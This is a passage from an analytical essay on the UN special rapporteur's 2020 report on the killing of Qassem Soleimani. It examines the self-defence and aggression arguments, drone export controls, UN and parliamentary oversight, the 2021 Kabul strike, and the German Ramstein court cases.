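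If human rights law applied, the strike is hard to defend. Callamard makes allowances for emergencies, and notes that the European Court accepted Russia's decision to use gas in a theatre siege, when the authorities had little time or control. But a drone strike takes planning. In paragraph 48 she finds that the strike was premeditated, that there was no sign anyone had considered an alternative other than calling it off, and that the information about an imminent threat was "remarkably vague". The United States also had not shown that any of the nine other people who died posed such a threat.

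Callamard's alternative is less convincing. She writes in paragraph 53 that the proper course was to work with others to bring Soleimani to justice in an international forum, but she does not say which forum, or who would have arrested a serving general on an official visit.

In paragraph 48, Callamard also mistakenly describes five of the dead as "civilians of Iraq". She gives the same men military status in paragraphs 12 and 68, and note 102 identifies all five as members of Kata'ib Hezbollah. She may have meant "citizens", the word she uses in paragraph 80. The mistake matters little under human rights law, which also protects soldiers who threaten nobody, but paragraph 48 is not evidence that the strike killed five civilians. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, made a different mistake in the Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at BYU Law School*, where he described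 everyone who died with Soleimani as a leader or member of Kata'ib Hezbollah. That description leaves out the four Iranians who died with him.

### Self-defence and the American letter

Under the Charter, the United States could act in self-defense only against an armed attack. It reported the strike to the Security Council in *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). The letter relies on "an escalating series of armed attacks" by Iran and the militias it supports, but contains neither Soleimani's name nor any claim that an attack was imminent. Callamard goes through the incidents in paragraphs 57 to 60, drawing heavily on Just Security's *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations*.

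| Incident in the US letter | Callamard's answer |
|---|---|
| An Iranian missile shot down an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft (19 June 2019) | It is doubtful that this was an armed attack, and it was long over |
| An Iranian drone threatened the warship USS Boxer (18 July 2019) | A threat is not an attack |
| Attacks on commercial ships and on Saudi Arabia (no dates given) | The United States was not the target, and no victim had asked it to use force |
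| Militia rocket attacks on bases in Iraq, including the fatal one of 27 December 2019 | The United States wrote only that Iran "backed" the militias, and giving weapons or logistical help is not an armed attack |
| Militia attack on the US embassy in Baghdad (31 December 2019) | None |

The missing answer matters because the embassy attack was the most recent incident. Just Security argues that the attack was not military or serious enough to be an armed attack, and Talmon and Heipertz also doubt that it would qualify on its own. Callamard also misdates the two summer incidents. She puts them almost six and almost five months before the strike, but each happened more than two weeks earlier than that. The correct dates would have helped her case.

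Callamard also makes her task easier by judging the incidents one by one. She acknowledges that the International Court of Justice has left open whether several smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack. Talmon and Heipertz leave out the summer incidents and count six attacks within two months, all by Kata'ib Hezbollah and all on US forces and installations in Iraq. Her objection that the incidents are unrelated in time or target does not apply to these six. They argue that if the series was still going on, the United States did not have to show that the next attack was imminent.

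Ney called imminence "a red herring" because Iran had already attacked and the United States expected it to do so again. Callamard answers with Just Security's image of a legal clock that resets once an attack is over. After that, a state may negotiate, go to the Security Council or prepare its defences, but it may not use force unless another attack is imminent. The drawback is that an attacker can fire a few rockets, stop, and be legally safe until it is about to fire again. But Ney's rule could justify force between almost any two hostile states. Iran claimed self-defence for its missile attack in its *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), and it too could point to a recent attack and threats of more. Callamard finds the Iranian strikes unlawful for the same reason as the American one, because Iran did not claim that an attack was under way or imminent.

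A continuing series of attacks by the militia would justify force against Iran only if Iran was responsible for them. Talmon and Heipertz set a higher bar for this than Callamard. She looks for "overall control" of the militia, a test from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, while they require "effective control" over the attacks themselves. On the day of the strike, the Pentagon said Soleimani had orchestrated the attacks, but the United States did not repeat this in its letter. It said there that it aimed to deter Iran and degrade the militias' abilities. To Callamard this sounds like retaliation, which the Charter never allows.

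Callamard argues in paragraph 55 that the letter should be the "sole basis" for judging the strike under the Charter. Durward Johnson, a US Army officer who teaches international law, rejects this in the Lieber Institute's *The UN Soleimani Report and the U.S. Article 51 Notification* (2020). Article 51 requires a state to report what it did, not to prove its case, and the Charter's drafters dropped a proposal to keep the Security Council "fully informed". Johnson is right about the duty to report, and Callamard breaks her own rule by using a tweet by Trump as evidence of his motives. But reporting a strike correctly does not make it lawful. Talmon and Heipertz accept that in court the United States would have to prove that the attacks were together grave enough.

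Meg Strickler, a lawyer interviewed in Mekay's *UN report* (2020), believed that the US government was withholding details of an imminent attack for security reasons. Callamard accepts in paragraph 64 that this is possible, but thinks officials' conflicting explanations make it unlikely. Waxman, in *Did Soleimani Pose an Imminent Threat?*, also criticised the administration's reasons as vague and shifting. Callamard thinks the United States should have given the Security Council a version of the evidence that protected its sources. Even Germany, an ally that blamed Iran for the earlier attacks, said it lacked the information to check the American justification.

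### Iraq's rights

Even a valid claim of self-defence against Iran would not explain why the United States could use force in Iraq. Iraq had not consented, and the strike also killed a senior officer of its armed forces. Iraq protested to the Security Council that the strike was aggression and a flagrant violation of the terms on which US troops were in the country. The American letter gives no justification for using force on Iraqi territory.

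The US defence secretary, Mark Esper, came close to invoking the "unwilling or unable" doctrine when he said he had repeatedly urged Iraqi leaders to do more to protect American forces. Callamard gives three replies in paragraphs 73 to 78. First, Soleimani's presence in Iraq did not mean that the threat from Iran was located there. He also travelled around the Middle East and apparently to Russia, so the same logic could justify strikes in those places. Second, the United States had not shown that an attack in Iraq was imminent or that killing a commander would prevent it. Third, Iraq was a partner in the fight against ISIL, and the United States did not consult it before the strike.

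Talmon and Heipertz rely on an older rule from wars between states. It allows a country at war to strike enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state cannot or will not stop them from operating there. They consider this rule well established, unlike the newer doctrine about terrorist groups, and the attacks on their shorter list happened in Iraq. Their argument is weaker on necessity. The United States had complained to Iraq about the militia's rockets, but there is no public evidence that it asked Iraq to detain Soleimani, expel him or cancel his visit.

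Because no justification was offered, Callamard concludes in paragraph 80 that the strike was an act of aggression against Iraq. In the Human Rights Committee's view, deaths resulting from aggression are automatically arbitrary, so it no longer matters whether Soleimani was a combatant or whether a conflict existed, though the Covenant must still apply abroad. This is the most direct argument for her conclusion, but it depends heavily on the strike counting as "aggression". The General Assembly's 1974 definition lets the Security Council decide that a breach is not grave enough to count, and in paragraph 59 of the main report she writes only that force without consent is "potentially" aggression. She needs more than an omission in a letter to support a firm finding.

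### A finding that new evidence could change

Callamard's conclusion in paragraph 82 is conditional, because she calls the deaths arbitrary "in light of the evidence that the US has provided to date". She is less careful elsewhere, admitting "genuine uncertainty" in paragraph 11 but writing in paragraph 67 that the one "certitude" is that both countries' strikes were unlawful. Paragraph 82 is better to cite because so many of her objections are about missing evidence.

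The American replies did not fill the gap. According to The Iran Primer's *UN*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called her conclusions "spurious" on 9 July 2020 and repeated the justification in the letter. State Department spokesperson Morgan Ortagus had accused her a day earlier of "whitewashing" Soleimani's past and "giving a pass to terrorists". That accusation is unfair, because paragraph 53 lists sanctions against him and alleged abuses by Iranian forces, and she wanted him brought to justice.

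In July 2021 the Justice Department released a redacted legal opinion on the strike (Anderson, *Justice Department Releases OLC Memo on Soleimani Strike*, 2021). The opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020), is mostly about whether the president needed approval from Congress. It also states that, under the law of war, military leaders who organise attacks on Americans may be legitimate targets. It repeats officials' conclusion that Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for more attacks, including through Iranian-sponsored militias in Iraq, but the public text gives no date or specific target for them. Just Security's *Time for the Biden Administration to Disavow the Dangerous Soleimani Legal Opinions* warned that future presidents could use the Trump administration's reasoning. Senator Durbin pointed out that majorities in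 both houses of Congress had already rejected part of that reasoning, the claim that a 2002 law authorising force in Iraq also covered Iran.

### Have states killed other foreign officials since?

In paragraph 63 of the main report, Callamard warns that states may kill senior foreign officers "in the absence of an obvious war" and justify it by calling them terrorists who might pose a threat in future.

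The closest later case is an air strike on Iran's consular building in Damascus on 1 April 2024, which killed Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a Quds Force general. Iran blamed Israel. Like Soleimani, Zahedi was an Iranian general targeted in a third country when no open war was under way. But the attackers reportedly used crewed jets, not drones.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and its opening strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, Mohammad Bagheri, and the head of the IRGC, Hossein Salami. Those killings began a 12-day war, which was already under way when Israel struck another senior commander, Ali Shadmani, four days later. The American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 also began with strikes on Iran's leadership, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

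Callamard was therefore right that governments would kill another state's top officials before open war began. But the killings of 2025 and 2026 opened large military campaigns, while she worried mainly about isolated strikes. They do not show that drones were decisive, since crewed aircraft played a central part in both campaigns. It is also hard to know whether the Soleimani strike encouraged these killings, because Iran had been accusing Israel of assassinating its nuclear scientists for a decade before the strike.

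Her legal argument is easier to apply to these cases than her prediction. The first-shot theory makes Bagheri and Salami lawful targets under the law of war, even though they died in the opening strikes. Under her reasoning about aggression, their deaths were arbitrary unless Israel was acting in lawful self-defence. The same applies to Shadmani's death, even though the war was already four days old when he was killed.

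## What did the report ask for on drone transfers and oversight, and what was done?

No international court has ruled on whether the killing of Soleimani was lawful. Courts, parliaments and UN bodies examine few drone strikes, and Callamard gives her explanation in paragraphs 22 to 29 and 65 to 82 of the main report.

### Why so few strikes are examined

States have a duty to investigate killings that may have been unlawful. Callamard writes that states with armed drones disclose little about their strikes and keep even their investigations of civilian deaths secret. This secrecy is sometimes deliberate policy, and in a note she cites President Trump's March 2019 order to stop publishing a yearly US count of strikes and deaths outside recognised war zones.

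Armies that count the dead from aerial video also tend to repeat their mistakes in the count, because a man whom analysts mistook for a fighter before the strike still looks like one afterwards. His family could correct the mistake, but Callamard knew of no system through which families could report a death. According to UN News, she told the Human Rights Council that it was "practically impossible to know" whether a person killed by a drone had been a lawful target.

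Few parliaments oversee drones, and governments generally don't have to ask parliament before carrying out a lethal strike. Courts have mostly declined to rule. Callamard cites the case of Noor Khan, whose father died in an American strike in Pakistan. Khan wanted English judges to examine Britain's alleged help with intelligence, but the Court of Appeal refused in 2014 because it would have had to pass judgment on the United States. In February 2016, an American court rejected a Yemeni family's claim because it raised a political question, according to the ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*.

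Callamard argues in paragraph 27 that a blanket refusal by courts to review strikes violates the right to life and the right to a remedy. Review is difficult for judges, who seldom see the intelligence, and voters can hold a government responsible for its foreign policy. But these are weak reasons for leaving the matter to politics if parliament doesn't know about the strikes either.

### The Security Council's silence

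A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. Callamard relies on *Quantum of Silence*, a 2019 Harvard Law School study by Dustin Lewis, Naz Modirzadeh and Gabriella Blum. They found that from 1945 to 2018 the Council formally responded to only about a tenth of the self-defence reports they identified. She suggests that a recent rise in vetoes by the permanent members may be the cause, but that can't explain a figure that covers more than 70 years.

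She also writes that the Council has questioned the legality of a targeted killing abroad only once, in resolution 573 of 1985, on Israel's bombing of the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia. But in resolution 611 of 1988, the Council condemned as aggression the raid that killed the organisation's deputy leader, Khalil al-Wazir, at his home in Tunisia. She may have left it out because Israel had not admitted to that killing, so there was no claim of self-defence to answer.

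Some scholars argue that if a state stretches the right of self-defence and nobody objects, the silence counts as consent and the law gradually changes. Callamard rejects this in paragraphs 71 to 78. The ban on force between states is a peremptory rule, which only another rule of the same rank can change. States may also stay quiet out of fear or lack of interest, or because they prefer to object in private. Many don't know there is anything to object to, because the UN does not routinely tell them about the letters.

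That last point holds only for obscure strikes, since every government knew that the United States had killed Soleimani. The point about rank is also open to challenge, because the dispute is over how far the self-defence exception extends, and states' later practice can help to interpret a treaty. I still think her conclusion is the better one under the law as the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, described it in 2018. The Commission said that a failure to react can be evidence of acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it.

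### What Callamard recommended

| Addressee | Requests |
|---|---|
| Security Council (para. 88) | Meet formally to debate every self-defence claim under Article 51 |
| UN Secretary-General (89) | Set up inquiries or fact-finding missions on drone killings |
| UN human rights office (90) | Send the Human Rights Council an annual report on drone strikes and casualties |
| UN member states (91) | Create a forum on Article 51 claims; agree standards for drones, or have like-minded states set up an expert group to write them; invite experts to classify conflicts publicly; restrict the veto on mass atrocities and self-defence claims, and have the General Assembly meet whenever a member uses it on them; support the Secretary-General's strategy for protecting civilians; adopt a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas |
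| States using armed drones (92) | Give evidence of an ongoing or imminent attack when claiming self-defence; set up a team to record and reduce civilian harm; investigate with outside sources and publish the findings |
| States assisting them (93) | Inform parliament; make officials criminally liable for complicity; follow human rights law where the assisting state is not in a conflict |
| States exporting drones (94) | Control transfers more strictly and monitor how buyers use the drones |
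| Parliaments (95) | Limit the cases in which governments can avoid open debate on force; debate the general policy on targeted killing |
| Armed groups (96) | Obey the law, investigate violations and report regularly on strikes and casualties |

None of these recommendations would ban armed drones. In paragraph 83, Callamard mentions the treaties against chemical weapons only to argue that a weapon's existence does not justify using it indiscriminately. In paragraph 92, she assumes that states will keep using drones.

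Early reactions were friendly but general. In the passage that Ireland's government reported to its parliament, the Oireachtas, the EU called for accountability "whoever the perpetrator is" but did not take up any particular recommendation. Ireland co-sponsored the resolution that extended the rapporteur's mandate for three years. Drone Wars UK's *New UN Special Rapporteur report on armed drones and targeted killing* was more specific, endorsing the UN inquiry, the annual casualty report and the process for agreeing standards.

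### Drone exports

In paragraph 94, Callamard asks exporting states for stricter controls on military drones and on technology with both civilian and military uses, with clear criteria to prevent irresponsible transfers. She also asks them to include civilian protection and respect for the law of war in their approvals and agreements for sales, training and continued support. She wants them to have a dedicated process for monitoring how exported drones are used, including the outcome of strikes and the effect on civilians.

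The part on dual-use technology is the hardest to carry out. A government can refuse to license the export of a Reaper, the large American attack drone, but farmers and hobbyists also buy many of the motors and cameras used in small drones. Callamard notes that armed groups have used off-the-shelf drones, and that the drones that hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019 had German and Chinese engines. Refusing to sell complete drones works no better if the buyer can get them from another country.

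The main international limit on exports of large drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement formed in 1987 that now has 35 members. The members agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. On 24 July 2020, fifteen days after Callamard presented her report, the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected large drones slower than 800 km/h as part of a less restricted category. In its *Statement Press Secretary Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports*, the White House called the existing standards outdated and unfair to American industry. Washington had been proposing changes to the regime to other members since 2017, so the decision was not a reply to Callamard. President Biden kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

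In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official said the change would make the United States the leading supplier of drones, a position it had been leaving to Turkish and Chinese competitors. The change also cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 Reapers, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). Saudi Arabia is among the 11 drone users Callamard names in paragraph 7.

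Supporters of the change argue that American restraint did not stop anyone from getting drones. The Washington Institute (2025) wrote that China, Turkey and others had filled the gap, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* called the targeted spread of American drones "part of the solution". They have a point, because American sales come with conditions. Buyers need permission to pass the drones on, and US officials check whether buyers are using them for the declared purpose. But the enhanced checks that the Congressional Research Service describes cover physical security and keeping track of the equipment, whereas Callamard wants exporters to find out whom the drones killed.

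Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued against the change in 2018, warning that looser rules for drones could set a precedent for looser rules on missiles.

The old Missile Technology Control Regime rules were always less useful for Callamard's purposes than they look. They are meant to stop the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the six factors members must consider do not include how the buyer treats civilians. Many drones also fall below the weight threshold. Turkey belongs to the regime, but its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, is below the threshold because it carries only about 150 kg. China is not a member, though it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

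An attempt to write rules specifically for armed drones had begun in October 2016, when the United States published a short declaration of principles on exporting and using them. Eventually 53 countries endorsed it, but Article 36's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative* criticised the principles as weak and vague. France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China were among the countries that did not sign at the launch, according to The Express Tribune's *US, other countries issue declaration on export, use of armed drones*.

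A smaller group of states then tried to draft more detailed standards. According to the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the talks stalled because the states, which included major drone producers and exporters, could not agree. PAX's *Why drones need to be part of the UN disarmament debate* adds that Portugal led a joint statement in 2024 on increasing discussion of armed drones among governments. This falls far short of the standards Callamard wanted.

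### What changed at the UN

Later UN diplomacy closely matched two of her requests to member states, though both ideas were older than her report. In April 2022 the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council. Liechtenstein led the effort, and Callamard had cited a Liechtenstein speech of January 2020 for the proposal. The rule covers vetoes on any subject, so it is broader than her request, but it does little about self-defence claims because the Council seldom votes on them and only a veto triggers a debate.

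In November 2022 more than 80 states, including the United States and Britain, endorsed a political declaration in Dublin on explosive weapons in populated areas. Ireland had led the talks, which began in 2019. The declaration is not binding. It covers artillery and bombs as well as missiles fired from drones. Russia, China and Israel did not endorse it.

In February 2021 Mexico, then a member of the Security Council, organised an informal meeting where states set out their legal views on Article 51 and self-defence against armed groups. Callamard had asked for a formal meeting on every claim of self-defence, but this one could not take decisions.

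UN investigators have also begun to document drone attacks on civilians in detail, at least in Ukraine. UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Drones* lists a 2025 report by the UN human rights office on short-range drones near the front line, and another by the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine about attacks in Kherson. Both cover a single war, whereas Callamard wanted an annual worldwide report. The Human Rights Council set up the commission to investigate violations in the war generally, not drone killings in particular.

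### The Kabul strike

A case from August 2021 illustrates what the investigations in paragraph 92 would involve. On 26 August a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in the city. The crew had followed the car for about eight hours, believing it was carrying explosives for another attack. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

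General Milley at first called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* published interviews with Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and security-camera footage of him filling containers with water. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, then reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law, even though a child was visible in the drone's video two minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

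The United States did some of what Callamard asks by admitting the error and publicly describing Said's findings. But the outside evidence came from journalists, and the newspaper had to sue to obtain the video and parts of the first military investigation. The last American troops left Kabul the day after the strike, but a dedicated casualty team would have contacted Ahmadi's family and employer itself, by telephone if necessary.

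It would also have needed to address harder legal questions: whether there was good evidence that afternoon of an imminent attack, whether the crew could have waited until the car was away from houses, and who had consented to American force in Afghanistan two weeks after its government had fallen. A finding that nobody broke the law of war would not settle the matter for Callamard, because human rights law also covers how a state plans an operation.

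In August 2022 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm, with a new centre of expertise, specialist staff in the military commands and common procedures for investigations. The plan resembles what Callamard asked for, but the Kabul strike and press investigations of air strikes in Iraq and Syria were more obvious causes. In early 2025 the Pentagon, under Pete Hegseth, moved to close the centre and the policy office behind the plan, although Congress had written the centre into law.

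### Scrutiny in Britain

Callamard wanted parliaments to review their own procedures, and a British case illustrates why. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of ISIL, in Syria. Parliament had not approved military action there, and the prime minister told MPs about the strike more than two weeks later. Two parliamentary committees investigated the killing, but according to Drone Wars UK, narrow remits and the government's refusal to share relevant information hampered both inquiries. The group also complained in 2020 that ministers had stopped saying where British drones were operating.

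British governments accept a convention that the House of Commons should normally debate military action in advance, but they make exceptions for emergencies and for operations that depend on surprise. In January 2024 the government bombed Houthi targets in Yemen with crewed jets and made its statement to MPs afterwards. A drone strike on one person would fit these exceptions even more easily.

### The Ramstein case

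Callamard found her most hopeful example in Germany. American drones over Yemen typically had crews in the United States, and the signals between them passed through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in south-western Germany. In August 2012 a strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family. Relatives sued Germany in 2014 to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein for such strikes.

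They lost in Cologne in 2015 but partly won on appeal in Münster in March 2019. The appeal court found considerable signs that American strikes in Yemen had broken international law, and it ordered the German government to make sure the United States used Ramstein lawfully. It was the first court to find large parts of the American drone programme probably unlawful, according to Just Security's *Legal Explainer German Court Reins In Support for U.S. Drone Strikes*.

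In paragraph 28 Callamard calls the judgment a "watershed" but adds that its value as a precedent was uncertain. Her summary leaves out that the court refused to order a ban because it considered drone strikes in Yemen permissible in principle, given the armed conflicts there. The court also accepted that Yemen's government had consented to the strikes.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the judgment on 25 November 2020, three months after the UN issued the final text of Callamard's report. It agreed that Germany could have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, but said this duty applied only to regular violations of international law, which the lower court had not established. It also held that the government had done enough by consulting the United States and obtaining assurances. Callamard had written that such assurances were not sufficient on their own.

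Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, concludes that the court made it practically impossible to win such a case. A family would have to prove a pattern of unlawful strikes using information that mostly belongs to the United States, and the court itself thought the United States was highly unlikely to provide it.

Two of the relatives took the case to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, and lost again on 15 July 2025. Frau and Brunner (2026) explain in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* that the judgment sets two conditions for a duty to protect people abroad from another state: a sufficient link to German state authority, and a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. When judging that risk, the court gives considerable weight to the German government's legal view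 if that view is defensible.

The family failed on the second condition because the court considered the American reading of the law of war defensible and found that US practice stayed within it. Accounts differ on whether the family met the first condition. Frau and Brunner write that the relay station was a sufficient connection, while Jones (2025), in *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, reports that the court found no sufficient connection.

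The court accepted Callamard's basic point that a state which helps with drone strikes can have a duty to the people those strikes endanger, even if they are foreigners in another country. It also said that reports by human rights organisations can count as evidence of the risk. But one unlawful strike would not be enough, however well a family could prove it, and the government's view of the law is hard to overcome. ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the family, called the hurdles high in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) but said that the ruling "leaves the door open for future cases".

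A Palestinian whose wife and baby daughter had died in Israeli attacks on Gaza next tried to use the ruling to challenge Germany's export licences for tank parts. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint, holding that Germany's export laws already met the state's general duty of protection. Two ECCHR lawyers object in *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the court never checked whether the government had followed those laws when it granted the licences.
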